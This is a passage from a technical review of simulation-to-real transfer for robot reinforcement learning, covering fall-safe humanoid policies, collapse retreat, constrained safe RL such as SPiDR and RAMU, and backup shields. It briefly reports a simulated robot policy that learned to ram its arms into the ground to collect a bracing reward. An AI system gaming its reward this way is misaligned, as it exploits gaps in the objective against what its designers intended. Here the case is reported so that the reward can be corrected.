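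Learning to simulate each motor separately also partly avoids the need to record real falls. A knee motor responds to what the knee is doing, whether the robot is walking or falling. Recordings of harmless movements should therefore improve the simulation of a stumble, as long as some of them are as fast and forceful as a stumble.

Randomization covers conditions that engineers cannot measure in advance. Dao and Fern vary the robot's mass, the friction of the floor, and the controller's stiffness and damping. Xu and colleagues vary friction between 0.25 and 1.75, use rough ground, and shove the simulated robot at random. The shoves give the policy practice at recovering the robot's balance, which varying the friction may not do. A policy that already walks well seldom comes close to falling, so it gets little of this practice unless the simulator keeps pushing the robot off balance.

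### A fall that the simulator could not reproduce

Engineers can also correct a simulator after the first real tests. Ordinary system identification, which compares the real and simulated runs moment by moment, works badly for walking, because tiny differences at the start grow until the two runs have little in common. Dao and Fern therefore ignore the order of events. They take all the values of one quantity, such as the angle of a knee, from the real run and from the simulated one, sort both lists, and average the differences:

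$$W = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left|x_{(i)} - y_{(i)}\right|,$$

where $x_{(i)}$ and $y_{(i)}$ are the $i$-th smallest values in each list. They combine this measure over the angles, speeds and commanded targets of all joints. A search program then adjusts a small network that adds a corrective torque to each joint until the total difference is as small as possible, and the policy continues its training in the corrected simulator.

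The researchers tested this by tying a spring to one rear leg of a real Go2. Under the original policy, the robot then stopped two metres short on a four-metre forward walk and failed altogether when commanded to walk sideways in one direction at 1 metre per second. They recorded 64 runs of four seconds each, a little over four minutes in total. After retraining, the robot ended the forward walk within 0.2 metres of the right distance and also completed the sideways walk. During the recordings it had managed only slower sideways walking, but this was enough for the correction to carry over. The results are errors in metres and degrees for each command, which don't measure how often the robot would fall in ordinary use.

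The method failed on Digit, a humanoid made by Agility Robotics. Digit's policy walked backwards on command in simulation, but the real robot became unstable and fell backwards whenever it received that command. The recordings therefore contained no successful backward steps. The search found no correction that made the simulated Digit fall as the real one did, and every policy retrained in the corrected simulator failed in the same way on the robot.

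Adding the recorded falls to the data would not have solved the problem. Many inaccurate simulators also make a robot fall, such as one with motors that are far too weak. A search that tries to match falls can select one of these, and the policy would then learn to cope with a fault the real robot does not have. Falls also vary widely, so two with the same cause can produce quite different recordings.

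Dao and Fern attribute part of this variation to termination. Each training episode ends early in a fall, so the policy rarely experiences states from which it cannot recover, and its actions in those states are "extremely noisy and inconsistent". This explanation is plausible because no reward depended on the policy's actions beyond the cut-off, so training did nothing to make those actions sensible. But Dao and Fern did not test it against a policy trained without termination, and they do not say how many times Digit fell.

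### A backflip without leg mass

Digit's simulator may have been wrong in a way nobody has identified. *Dynamic Policy Learning for Legged Robot with Simplified Model Pretraining and Model-Homotopy-Inspired Transfer* (Kang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes a failure with a much clearer cause. The researchers first trained policies for the Unitree Go1, another small four-legged robot, in a simplified simulator that treated the robot as one rigid block with weightless legs. Training there is fast, and a policy can learn difficult movements, such as a backflip, that it fails to learn when it starts in a full simulation.

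On the real robot, the policy from the simple simulator trotted without falling but kept to the commanded speed poorly, with a typical error of 0.53 metres per second at a command of 1 metre per second. The same approach failed completely for the backflip. The simulator error that had only made the trot inaccurate caused the robot to land on its back. Once the robot is in the air, its angular momentum is nearly fixed, so it turns more slowly when its mass is spread out. Real legs have mass, so extending them slows the rotation. If this raised the robot's resistance to turning by 20%, a take-off meant for a full 360 degrees would produce only 300.

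Kang and colleagues then moved the policy gradually into a full simulation. Over 900 rounds of training, they raised the legs' mass from 1% to 100% of its true value while keeping the robot's total mass constant. The resulting policy succeeded in 9 of 10 consecutive backflips on the Go1. The full simulation also included motor delays, realistic motor limits and randomized friction, so leg mass may not explain the whole improvement. Nine successes in ten are also compatible with a true failure rate as high as 39%. Other policies have broken safety limits on the Go1 that they had met in simulation.

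In one simulated test, Kang and colleagues compared this policy with one that had learned to imitate a recorded backflip in episodes that stopped early when something went wrong. The policy trained without early stopping withstood larger disturbances, though neither had been trained with any. Kang and colleagues suggest that its training included a wider range of bad positions, from which it learned to steady the robot. The two policies also differed in other ways, including how they began training, so the result only weakly supports Dao and Fern's explanation.

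### Training a robot to fall well

A policy for protecting a falling robot must train on the part of the fall that training for walking leaves out. Three recent projects have trained policies this way for the Unitree G1, a humanoid robot 1.3 metres tall and weighing 35 kilograms.

Xu and colleagues stop an episode early only if the joints or body exceed a speed limit, so touching the ground no longer ends it. Each episode starts at a random moment in a human demonstration of falling and getting up. The robot's motors are first switched off for 0.04 to 1 second, so the robot is often already falling when the policy takes over. The episode then lasts ten seconds, long enough to land, get up and stay standing. They use only five demonstrations, and the policy has to match only occasional poses from them, so it can learn its own movements in between.

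Without termination, the reward has to make hard landings costly. The simulated robot does not break, so designers need measurable quantities that stand in for damage. In Xu and colleagues' reward, the penalty for the fall itself is

$$10^{-7}\sum_B |\lambda_B|^2 \;+\; 5\times10^{-3}\sum_B m_B|a_B| \;+\; 2\times10^{-6}\sum_B |\dot{F}_B|^2,$$

where, for each body part $B$, $\lambda_B$ is the contact force, $m_B$ the mass, $a_B$ the acceleration and $\dot{F}_B$ the rate at which force changes. Squaring the contact force favours landings that spread the load. A force of 1,000 newtons on one body part costs four times as much as 250 newtons on each of four parts.

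The choice of penalties matters a great deal. Shi, Lyu and Wang (2025), in *Discovering Self-Protective Falling Policy for Humanoid Robot via Deep Reinforcement Learning*, first rewarded the robot directly for bracing with its arms. The policy learned to ram its straight arms into the ground, which earned the reward but would probably have broken a real robot's arm joints. This is a simple form of model exploitation, because the simulator leaves out the joint damage.

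The final reward penalises contact forces on the whole body, with an extra penalty for the head, torso and pelvis. It also penalises high torque and joints that slam into their end stops. During training, the simulator either disables one of the robot's motors or shoves the robot from any direction, with forces that increase from 50–350 newtons at first to 150–850 newtons by the end. Without human falls to copy, the policy learned to bend the robot's arms into a triangular brace and spread its legs to lower its body.

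In simulation, Shi and colleagues compared this policy with a limp robot, a robot that held its default pose, and an ordinary walking policy. The limp robot did worst. The walking policy produced higher contact forces and harder impacts at the joints than holding the default pose did. This result is the most direct support for the claim that walking policies behave badly once a fall has begun, although the experiment does not show whether termination was the reason.

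The gains from elaborate rewards can be small. In one simulated comparison, Xu and colleagues found that the mean peak force inside the joints was 41.9 newtons for a policy that only followed human poses, and 41.0 newtons after they added damage penalties and trained it further. The standard deviations were about 20 newtons, so the penalties made almost no difference on this measure.

In *Unified Perceptive Fall Safety for Humanoids*, Azulay, Xu and colleagues (2026) added a depth camera to the robot's head so that the policy could detect a staircase before the robot landed on it. They trained one policy with exact data about the simulated terrain, then trained a second to reproduce the first one's behaviour from the camera and joint sensors. In simulation, the robot recovered from a fall and stayed up in 90.5% of trials with the second policy, compared with 71.2% for a version without the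 camera. The peak contact force averaged 2.0 kilonewtons, nearly six times the robot's weight.

All these force figures come from simulators, where contact is among the hardest things to model. The three groups report no impact forces from the real G1, so they have not shown that their policies reduce damage on hardware by the amounts measured in simulation.

### Falls and get-ups on the real G1

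Shi and colleagues pushed a real G1 over as it walked on the spot, and their photographs show it bracing with the triangular arms, but they do not state how many times they did this. They also switched to the falling policy themselves at the moment of the push, whereas a robot at work would have to detect that it was falling. Xu and colleagues show pictures of the robot softening a fall and regaining its balance after half a second without motor power, but they do not report the number of trials either.

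Azulay and colleagues tested six kinds of real fall, with five trials of each. They pushed the robot backwards, forwards and sideways on flat ground, forwards off a raised platform, and straight and diagonally towards stairs. They kept the policy off until the robot had tilted by 20 degrees, so that it could not prevent the fall. On flat ground, the versions with and without the camera both recovered reliably from forward and backward pushes. In sideways falls and diagonal falls on the stairs, the version without the camera sometimes got up after an unsafe impact to the upper body. The camera version recovered more often without such an impact, a difference that would not have shown up if they had recorded only whether the robot stood up again.

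Getting up is easier to test because the robot can start on the ground. Xu and colleagues compared their policy with the manufacturer's routine and with HoST, an earlier method for learning to stand up without human demonstrations. They tested each one ten times on a flat mat and ten times on plastic sheets laid over the mat.

| Controller | Stood up on the mat | Stood up on the slippery surface |
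|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues' policy | 10 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| Manufacturer's routine | 10 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| HoST | 1 of 10 | 0 of 10 |

The table provides no evidence that the new policy gets up more reliably than the manufacturer's fixed sequence of movements, since a difference of one success in ten means very little. The fixed sequence's perfect score on the mat may depend on the starting position, because Azulay and colleagues found that it worked only when the robot lay face up on flat ground.

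In Xu and colleagues' simulator, HoST stood up on flat ground in 99.4% of trials, slightly more often than their own policy at 96.3%. On the real robot, HoST succeeded in 1 of 10 trials and their policy in all 10. With HoST, the robot's legs often crossed on the mat and it lost its balance. The researchers had retrained HoST from its published code, so another version might have done better.

Scores in simulation also change with the choice of terrain. Xu and colleagues' policy recovered in 93% of trials on uneven ground and 56% on wavy ground. When Azulay and colleagues tested the same policy on a mixture of slopes, stairs and rough surfaces, it stood up from the ground in 35% of trials and recovered from falls in 22%. The two papers share authors, so unfamiliarity with the policy or a faulty installation is unlikely to explain the lower scores.

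### Retreating from ground that gives way

Another approach delays the end of the episode instead of removing it. *Memory-Efficient Parallel Policy Learning for Collapse-Reactive Retreat via Hybrid Terrain Modeling* (Kadokawa, Matsunaga and colleagues, 2026) trains a version of the Go2 with wheels on its feet to back away when the ground collapses under it. An episode still ends if the robot tips over or drops through the hole, but it continues after a wheel loses its support, so the robot can practise reacting in the seconds between the collapse and the fall. Without a camera, the policy has to infer the collapse from the movement of the robot's body and joints.

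Thousands of simulated robots can share one solid floor, but if the floor can collapse, one robot can fall into a hole that another has made. Even with two robots per floor, this happened in about 28% of the runs that reached the weak area, and the success rate of the finished policies dropped from about 70% to 50%. Giving each robot its own floor of movable blocks prevents the interference but soon fills the computer's memory.

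Kadokawa and colleagues instead left a hole in the simulated floor and used calculated forces to hold the robots up over it. For each robot, the program stores how much support remains, from full to none, and scales the upward force on the wheels to match. When support reaches zero, any wheel over the hole drops. The stored values use so little memory that over 100 times as many robots could train at once as on a floor of fine blocks. The program produces three kinds of collapse: sudden loss of support, gradual sinking, and a sideways slip followed by a drop.

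The researchers acknowledge that these rules are not physical models of soil. To test whether this mattered, they ran the policy in a separate simulation that built the ground from particles. The policy retreated successfully in 82% of trials there, compared with 94% in its own simulator.

The policy did much worse against kinds of collapse that were missing from its training. When the researchers left out one of the three kinds, the typical success rate against it fell to about 40% or lower, and to below 10% for sudden loss of support. A policy trained only on collapses during forward driving succeeded in more than 85% of trials for every forward approach, but in fewer than 20% when the robot backed into the hole. Both results fit the warning in *Concrete Problems* that an agent may learn only the particular catastrophes in its simulator.

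For the real-world tests, Kadokawa and colleagues built a floor of blocks with a gap 40 centimetres wide and covered or filled the gap in four ways. They compared their policy with two alternatives. Both paired a walking policy trained on solid ground with a detector that triggered a retreat when it detected a collapse. One detector was a neural network. The other, called a digital double, ran a simulation alongside the robot and checked for differences between the two. They trained five policies for each method and tested each policy five times in every scenario.

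| Real collapse | Collapse-trained policy, mean successes in 5 trials | Walking policy with network detector | Walking policy with digital double |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thin sponge sheet that gives way on contact | More than 4 | Almost none | Fewer than half |
| Rubber sheet that sinks, then gives way | More than 4 | Almost none | Fewer than half |
| Wooden blocks that slip into the gap | Fewest of the four scenarios, but best of the three methods | About half or fewer | Fewer than half |
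| Plastic balls that avalanche when their support drops | More than 4 | About half or fewer | Fewer than half |

Kadokawa and colleagues conclude that the walking policies of the robots with detectors could not keep them balanced once support was gone, so an early warning was of little use. In a simulated comparison, these robots received the order to retreat no later than the collapse-trained robot did, but they still fell in more than 80% of trials at every speed tested. The collapse-trained robot stayed up in more than 90%.

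The collapse-trained policies had 25 real trials per scenario, or 100 in total. This is much better evidence than the 10 backflips on the Go1, the 20 get-ups by Xu and colleagues' policy, or the 5 trials per setting in Azulay and colleagues' work. It is enough to show a large advantage over the walking policies, but far too little to show that falls are rare. Showing with 95% confidence that a robot falls less than once in 1,000 collapses would require about 3,000 trials in a row without a fall.

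In simulation, the policy's success rate stayed above 80% if the ground gave way within 20 centimetres of the robot's first contact with the weak area. If the robot had driven much farther before the collapse, it rarely escaped, probably because too few of its wheels were still on firm ground, and more training may not fix this. Without a camera, the robot can also mistake a step down onto solid ground for a collapse and retreat unnecessarily. On simulated downhill steps, these retreats caused more failures than falls did. Kadokawa and colleagues recommend adding terrain sensors where such steps are common.

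## Safety limits met in simulation and broken on real robots

Designers can set a limit on unsafe events and train for the best policy that stays within it, whereas a penalty for falling or crashing doesn't control how often the finished policy will do so. But a policy that stays within its limit in simulation may exceed it on hardware. *SPiDR* (As, Qu and colleagues, 2025) reports this for a small race car and a Unitree Go1. Policies trained with a safety limit and ordinary domain randomization met their limits in simulation but went far over them on the real machines. The researchers then changed the training so that both machines stayed within their limits.

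### Costs and budgets

Constrained reinforcement learning keeps two separate totals. The reward measures how well the robot does its task, and the cost counts unsafe events, for example one unit for every step in which the robot touches an obstacle. Training looks for the policy $\pi$ that solves

$$\max_{\pi} J(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad C(\pi) \le d,$$

where $J$ is the expected total reward, $C$ is the expected total cost, and $d$ is the budget. Both totals usually include the discount factor $\gamma$.

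With this method, designers don't have to guess how large a catastrophe penalty should be. In one common version, the training program subtracts a multiple of the cost from the reward, raising the multiple while the policy's cost is above the limit and lowering it while the cost is below. In another, whenever the estimated cost is above the limit, the program ignores the reward and trains the policy only to reduce the cost.

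A smaller budget gives more protection. Suppose each unsafe step counts as 1 against the budget, with no discounting. A budget of 0.01 per run then keeps the chance of any unsafe step at or below 1%, because any run with an unsafe step counts as at least 1. A budget of 5 allows five unsafe steps in every run, or a hundred in one run out of 20. Discounting loosens the limit further. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a crash after 300 steps counts as only about 0.05.

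### An average that hides a certain crash

With domain randomization, the simplest limit applies to the average cost over all the simulators:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\xi}\left[C_{\xi}(\pi)\right] \le d,$$

where $\xi$ stands for the settings of one simulator. Suppose that a car brakes for a wall 10 metres away, and that its simulators use four friction coefficients equally often. A car travelling at speed $v$ on a surface with friction coefficient $\mu$ stops after $v^2/(2\mu g)$ metres, where $g$ is the acceleration due to gravity.

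| Friction coefficient | Stopping distance from 10 m/s | Stopping distance from 8 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 12.7 m | 8.2 m |
| 0.6 | 8.5 m | 5.4 m |
| 0.8 | 6.4 m | 4.1 m |
| 1.0 | 5.1 m | 3.3 m |

From 10 metres per second, the car hits the wall on the most slippery surface and stops in time on the other three. If a crash costs 1, the average cost across the four surfaces is 0.25. That is within a budget of 0.30, so training will accept this speed if driving faster earns more reward. But on a real road with a friction coefficient of 0.4, the car crashes every time.

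One of the simulators in this example matches the real road exactly, so simulator error does not explain the failure. The policy crashed in that simulator throughout training, but those crashes did not change the policy because the average across simulators was already acceptable.

### Limits on the worst case

Robust training addresses this by applying the budget to each simulator separately, so the cost must be below 0.30 even on the worst surface. This rules out a speed of 10 metres per second but allows 8. The method is difficult in practice because the worst simulator changes as the policy changes. The training program has to keep searching for it, often by training a second policy to make conditions harder for the first. The conditions that are worst for safety may also differ from those that are worst for task performance.

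*Risk-Averse Model Uncertainty for Distributionally Robust Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Queeney and Benosman, 2023) proposed a compromise called RAMU. It replaces the average over possible dynamics with a risk measure, which gives more weight to the bad cases. One such measure averages only the worst part of the range, such as the worst half. For the braking car, that half consists of the surface where it crashes and one where it doesn't, so the cost at 10 metres per second is 0.50, which is over budget.

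The researchers proved that this is equivalent to worst-case training against an imaginary opponent who can change how likely each kind of dynamics is, but only within bounds set by the risk measure. Averaging the worst half corresponds to letting the opponent double any surface's probability. The friction of 0.4 then goes from a quarter of the cases to half, which gives the same cost of 0.50. The program can calculate the risk measure directly, so it does not have to search for the opponent's best move. RAMU also needs data from only one training environment, which helps when no fast, adjustable simulator exists.

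*Optimal Transport Perturbations for Safe Reinforcement Learning with Robustness Guarantees* (2023) describes a stricter method than RAMU, one that prepares policies for the worst dynamics. The paper reports that policies trained this way stayed safe in 87% of the simulated test environments, compared with 80% for RAMU, which uses a milder opponent and earned slightly more reward.

### A bound on the real cost

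SPiDR, which is short for "Sim-to-real via Pessimistic Domain Randomization", keeps the average over simulators but adds something to the cost. The reason comes from a lemma that limits how far the real cost can exceed the simulated one:

$$C_{\text{real}}(\pi) \le \mathbb{E}_{\xi}\left[C_{\xi}(\pi)\right] + \frac{\gamma L_C}{1-\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_{\xi}\,\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)}\left[D_{\xi}(s,a)\right].$$

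The first term on the right is the average cost in simulation, which training already keeps within budget. The second grows with the mismatch between the simulated and real dynamics. For a state $s$ and action $a$, $D_{\xi}(s,a)$ is the distance between the robot's next state in simulator $\xi$ and its next state in the real world. If the next state is partly random, $D_{\xi}(s,a)$ measures how far one set of outcomes would have to move, on average, to match the other. $L_C$ is the most the expected future cost can change when the robot's state changes by one unit.

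The factor $\gamma/(1-\gamma)$ accounts for small errors that add up over time. It equals 99 when $\gamma = 0.99$. If moving the robot by a metre changes its expected future cost by at most 1, an average mismatch of one millimetre per step can add about 0.1 to the real cost. That would be a third of the budget in the braking example.

The inner average covers only the states and actions that the policy encounters in simulation, so a policy can reduce the bound by avoiding states and actions where the simulator is inaccurate. To encourage this, As and colleagues add the mismatch at each step to that step's cost. To be conservative, they use the largest mismatch over all the simulators. If the total cost with this addition is within budget, then by the lemma the real cost is too.

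The difficulty is that nobody can calculate the mismatch without knowing the real dynamics.

### A penalty on disagreement

As a substitute, SPiDR measures how much the simulators disagree with each other. It gives $n$ randomized simulators the same state and action and calculates the variance of their predictions:

$$v(s,a) = \sum_{j} \operatorname{Var}\left(s_{1,j}, \ldots, s_{n,j}\right),$$

where $s_{i,j}$ is the $j$-th component of the next state in simulator $i$, such as one joint's angle. The penalised cost is then

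$$\tilde{c}(s,a) = c(s,a) + \lambda\, v(s,a),$$

where $\lambda$ sets how cautious the policy should be. Training goes as follows:

1. The program draws a batch of randomized simulators in which the robot will act. For each one, it also draws an ensemble of $n$ further simulators that serve only for comparison.
2. At each step, the policy picks an action. The main simulator returns the next state, the reward and the ordinary cost.
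3. Every simulator in the ensemble calculates its own next state from the same starting point and action.
4. The program calculates the variance $v$ and adds $\lambda v$ to the cost for that step.
5. The run continues from the main simulator's next state, and the ensemble's predictions are no longer needed.
6. An ordinary constrained training method uses the recorded rewards and penalised costs to improve the policy, and the process repeats.

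Steps 3 and 4 are the only real additions to ordinary domain randomization, so engineers can keep most of their existing software.

In the braking example, suppose the whole stop counts as one step. The variance of the four stopping distances is 8.4 square metres from 10 metres per second and 3.4 from 8. With $\lambda = 0.01$, the penalised cost at the higher speed is $0.25 + 0.084 = 0.334$, which is over the budget of 0.30. At the lower speed there are no crashes, so the penalised cost is 0.034. Training therefore favours 8 metres per second, at which the car stops within 8.2 metres even on the most slippery surface.

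If $\lambda$ is below about 0.006, the penalty is too small to rule out driving at 10 metres per second. If $\lambda$ is above about 0.087, the penalty also rules out 8 metres per second, even though the car never crashes at that speed.

SPiDR penalizes unpredictability whether or not it is dangerous, while worst-case training restricts only harmful outcomes. SPiDR would penalize a car for skidding across an empty car park, even though there is nothing to hit. As and colleagues acknowledge that a policy may avoid high-reward states that are uncertain in simulation but safe in reality.

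Unpredictable states often seem to be dangerous. In simulations of a four-legged robot, disagreement rose sharply when the robot stumbled or flipped over. For a pole balancing on a moving cart, disagreement was highest near the upright position, where a tiny difference determines which way the pole falls. Disagreement also increased with the force of the action, so the penalty tends to favour gentler control.

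### The race car and the Go1

The race car was a remote-controlled model that had to reach a goal without hitting any of three obstacles or leaving a rectangular arena. Each collision with an obstacle was scored by the car's kinetic energy, so faster collisions counted as worse. A motion-capture system supplied the car's position. The researchers trained policies from five random starting points for each method and tested each policy five times on the real car.

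Policies trained with ordinary domain randomization stayed within budget in simulation but far exceeded it in reality. SPiDR's policies stayed within budget in both and did better at the task. The ordinary policies drove so fast that the real car often overshot the goal, while SPiDR's more cautious policies slowed down in time.

The training simulators left out the interaction between the tyres and the ground, and varying the other settings more widely did not make up for this. In a separate test, As and colleagues trained policies in the simple simulator and ran them in a more detailed one that included tyre forces. When they widened the range of one throttle setting from 0.4–0.6 to 0.1–0.9, policies trained with ordinary randomization still exceeded the safety limit in the detailed simulator.

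They also lowered the budget during training to try to keep the real cost below the original limit. This reduced the cost on the real car but did not bring it within the limit, even when the training budget was zero. Training failed to find a policy that met the zero budget. A lower budget also makes a policy equally cautious everywhere, including where the simulator is accurate, whereas SPiDR's penalty is largest where the simulators disagree.

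On the Go1, a step counted against the limit if any joint was in the outer quarter of its range of movement on either side, since extreme leg positions can make the legs hit each other and cause a fall or damage. The researchers chose this measure because the robot's sensors measure joint angles reliably. Every policy had to follow the same sequences of walking and turning commands in ten real trials.

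Ordinary randomization again met the limit in simulation but broke it on the real robot, while SPiDR again met it in both. The reward dropped by about the same amount for both methods, so the extra caution did not noticeably slow the robot down. The results were similar with a different reinforcement learning algorithm.

These trials are good evidence that an average across simulators can badly underestimate how much a real robot will violate its safety limits. They are weaker evidence about catastrophes, because a robot can move a joint too far many times without falling, and ten trials per policy would probably not reveal a rare fall.

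On the Go1, RAMU's policies followed their commands in 12% of trials and fell in the rest, while SPiDR's completed every trial. But RAMU had trained in a single simulator with fixed settings, and a lack of variety alone can make a policy fail on hardware. RAMU could be combined with domain randomization, according to As and colleagues, but they did not test the combination. On the standard simulated benchmarks, RAMU and SPiDR performed about equally well.

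The researchers tested SPiDR on six simulated tasks. In most of them, the test varied something that had stayed fixed in training, such as the length of a walking robot's torso or the friction under a four-legged one. Unlike ordinary randomization, SPiDR stayed within budget in all six. The total penalty also exceeded the gap between training and test costs in every task, though only just for the humanoid.

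In three of the tasks, ensemble sizes ranged from 1 to 128 simulators. With 8 or more, every policy stayed within budget, and larger ensembles made little difference to the reward. Training with up to 32 simulators took only slightly longer, so the extra computation is a minor drawback, at least for simulators as fast as these.

Choosing $\lambda$ is a bigger problem. The researchers first estimated the typical size of the disagreement in simulation and picked a range of $\lambda$ that made the penalty about as large as the ordinary cost. On the real robot, they started with the largest value and lowered it until the measured cost was close to the budget. They argue that safety is still zero-shot, because the first policy on the robot is the most cautious and later trials only improve performance. That holds if the first value is large enough, but knowing this beforehand requires a good estimate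 of how inaccurate the simulator is.

A policy trained without SPiDR can also stay as safe on a real robot as it was in simulation. *Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Post-Training Reachability Verification for Robot Navigation* (2026) describes a navigation policy for a wheeled Jackal robot, trained with a limit on its worst outcomes instead of its average ones. Over 500 real trials, its safety rate was 99.2%, compared with 99.1% in simulation, but the rate at which it reached the goal fell from 98.3% to 90.0%. The real laboratory had the same layout as the simulated one, which removed one likely source of error. Still, 500 trials are far more than most real-world tests of this kind include, and they show that safety can transfer better than performance when a policy keeps a wide safety margin.

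### Errors that every simulator shares

Disagreement among simulators reveals only the errors they do not all share. Suppose the real car's brakes respond 0.3 seconds late and none of the simulators includes the delay. At 8 metres per second, the car travels another 2.4 metres before it starts to slow down. On the most slippery surface, its stopping distance becomes 10.6 metres and it hits the wall. The variance among the simulators is still 3.4, so the penalty does not reflect the delay.

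SPiDR's guarantee deals with such errors by assumption. As and colleagues show that, with high probability, the largest mismatch $D_{\max}$ satisfies

$$D_{\max}(s,a) \le r_n + k\,\varepsilon + m\,v(s,a),$$

where $k$ and $m$ are constants and $r_n$ shrinks as the ensemble grows. The term $k\varepsilon$ does not shrink, because $\varepsilon$ measures how far the real dynamics may lie from the whole collection of simulated ones. A hundred more simulators with the same missing delay would leave it unchanged.

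The algorithm uses only $\lambda v$. A large enough $\lambda$ can make up for the leftover term if the simulators always disagree at least a little, which is another assumption. But calculating how large $\lambda$ must be would require knowing $\varepsilon$, which would take real data. The measure behind $\varepsilon$ also becomes infinite if something that can happen in reality has zero probability in every simulator, so the guarantee would not cover a robot on a collapsing floor if all the simulated floors were solid.

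The proof of the lemma also assumes that the expected future cost changes gradually with the robot's state, so that $L_C$ is finite. This assumption fits collisions badly. If a car stops a centimetre short of a wall, one more centimetre would raise the cost from 0 to 1, so $L_C$ would have to be at least 100 per metre. A mismatch of one millimetre per step could then add 9.9 to the bound, far more than any useful budget. Random variation in the dynamics partly smooths out the jump, but near a crash the bound can easily be too loose to use.

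As and colleagues give an example in which ordinary randomization fails even though all the simulators are close to reality. A robot chooses between two actions. Each leads either to a state that brings both reward and cost or to a harmless state that brings neither. In every simulator, the first action leads to the costly state 60% of the time and the second 50% of the time. In reality, the figures are 70% and 60%. If the safety limit allows the costly state 60% of the time, the robot learns to take the first action because it earns more reward, and then exceeds the limit in reality.

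The example shows the weakness of ordinary randomization, but SPiDR's penalty does not reveal the error either. The variance is about 0.24 for the first action, which is unsafe, and 0.25 for the second, so the unsafe action gets a slightly smaller penalty. The penalty can still help by using up part of the budget whichever action the robot takes, but this works like lowering the budget, which was not enough for the real race car.

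SPiDR succeeded on the race car even though its simulators all left out the tyre forces, probably because the simulators' predictions differed most during hard driving, when tyre forces also matter most. The penalty on these differences made the car slow down, which also protected it from the error caused by the missing tyre forces. Such a penalty will often protect against other errors in this way, since many grow with speed and force, but a delayed sensor or an unexpected pedestrian may not follow this pattern. A penalty on uncertainty has also failed in a simulator learned from recordings that contained no falls.

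### Backup policies and trials on the real machine

Another approach is to add a second controller that intervenes when the main policy chooses a dangerous action. In *Sim-to-Lab-to-Real*, Hsu, Ren and colleagues (2023) trained two policies for a robot that navigates indoors with a camera. A performance policy steers the robot toward the goal, and a backup policy only avoids obstacles. A separate network, the safety critic, estimates how close the robot would come to a collision if the backup policy took over. When the estimate passes a threshold, the backup policy overrides the performance policy and steers the robot away.

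The training has a stage called the Lab between the first simulator and the real world. It is more realistic than the first simulator, and As and colleagues describe it as fine-tuning in a detailed simulator that requires a lot of computation. The backup policy already protects the robot at this stage, so the performance policy can explore with fewer collisions.

The last step gives a statistical guarantee. The method trains a probability distribution over policies, rather than a single policy, and measures how well they do in a sample of environments. A theorem from learning theory then turns these results into a minimum expected rate of success and safety in new environments. According to the first author's summary of *Sim-to-Lab-to-Real*, the guaranteed rates were between 70 and 90%.

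This kind of guarantee does not need a bound on the mismatch in dynamics, but it normally assumes that new environments come from the same source as the sample, so it would not cover a building unlike any in the Lab. A guaranteed minimum of 90% also allows one run in ten to fail. Hsu and colleagues tested the robot in ten real indoor spaces, which is a useful check on whether the approach works at all but too few to confirm a low failure rate.

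A backup policy learned in simulation can be wrong about where danger begins, just like the policy it protects. *Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety* (2026) describes a shield that also blocks unsafe actions, but it uses a short-range laser sensor and has been mathematically checked against a list of safety requirements. In real tests on a Stretch 2 robot, there were no collisions in 18 runs with the shield, compared with a collision rate of 27.8% without it. The robot reached its goal in 61.1% of runs either way. The shield made a clear difference, though 18 runs without a collision are compatible with a true collision rate as high as 15%. The guarantee depends on correctly calibrated sensors. If the laser fails to detect a glass door, the shield may let the robot drive into it.

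The third option is to learn about safety cautiously on the real robot. *SafeAPT* (Kaushik, Arndt and Kyrki, 2022) first produces a large and varied collection of policies in simulation. The robot then tries one policy at a time. After each trial, the program updates two statistical models that start from the simulated results. One predicts each policy's real reward, and the other predicts whether it will be safe. The program uses them to choose the most promising policy that it expects to be safe, and finds a good one within a few minutes of real operation.

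SafeAPT can correct an error that all the simulators share, because a real trial includes the late brakes or tyre forces that they leave out. But it has to choose the first policy before it has any real data, and that policy may crash. The method aims to minimise unsafe trials but does not rule them out, so it is suitable for a robot arm that may bump into a table and much less suitable for an aircraft.

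### A guarantee for layered controllers

All the methods so far treat the gap between simulation and reality as a single quantity. In *Safety Guarantees in Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning for Cascade Dynamical Systems*, Rabiei, Mishra and Paternain (2026) obtain a more specific guarantee by looking at one source of error. A drone moves sideways by tilting, so its position depends on its tilt but not vice versa. Engineers can therefore train a policy in a simplified simulator where the drone reaches any commanded tilt instantly. On the full drone, a conventional controller follows the commands with a lag.

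The researchers define safety as never leaving a permitted region during a flight of fixed length. If the policy leaves it with probability at most $\delta$ in the simplified simulator, then on the full drone

$$P(\text{safe}) \ge 1 - \delta - \frac{L}{1-\alpha}\left(e_0 + \beta D\right).$$

Here $e_0$ is the expected initial difference between the actual and commanded tilt, and $D$ is an upper bound on the expected total size of the command changes during the flight. The controller leaves at most a fraction $\alpha$ of the tilt error after each step, and each change in the command adds at most $\beta$ times its size to the error. $L$ limits how much a tilt error can change the probabilities of the drone's next position and speed.

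In the proof, the probabilities in the two models differ at each step of the flight by at most $L$ times the expected tilt error. Each error is multiplied by $\alpha$ at every later step, so its total contribution is at most $1/(1-\alpha)$ times its original size. Adding up these contributions gives the largest possible loss of safety.

With $\delta = 0.025$, $L = 0.1$, $\alpha = \beta = 0.5$, $e_0 = 0$ and $D = 1$, the loss is 0.1, and the drone stays safe with a probability of at least 87.5%. If the policy commands ten times as much tilting, the loss is 1 and the bound guarantees nothing. The guarantee is therefore stronger with a fast inner controller and a policy that changes its commands gently, and it is of little use for long or agile flights.

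Rabiei and colleagues tested the idea on a simulated drone that had to reach a point at the edge of the permitted region. They varied the speed and damping of the inner controller and tested each version from 100 starting positions. The drone left the region only when the controller was both slow and poorly damped, and these controllers also followed the commanded tilt worst.

That agrees with the direction of the bound but does not test its size. The simulated drone's equations contain no random disturbances, so any tilt error is certain to change the next state, and $L$ has no finite value. The theorem also assumes that the simplified simulator is exact except for the lag, so it does not cover a wrong mass, a gust of wind or a faulty position estimate, which caused real crashes in drone racing.

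### Keeping a plasma where the simulator is accurate

When engineers know where their simulator is wrong, they can account for the errors directly in training. Degrave, Felici and colleagues (2022), in *Magnetic control of tokamak plasmas through deep reinforcement learning*, did this for a tokamak, a ring-shaped machine that holds extremely hot gas, or plasma, in place with magnetic fields. Their policy, trained only in simulation, set the voltages of all 19 magnetic coils of TCV, a research tokamak in Switzerland, 10,000 times a second.

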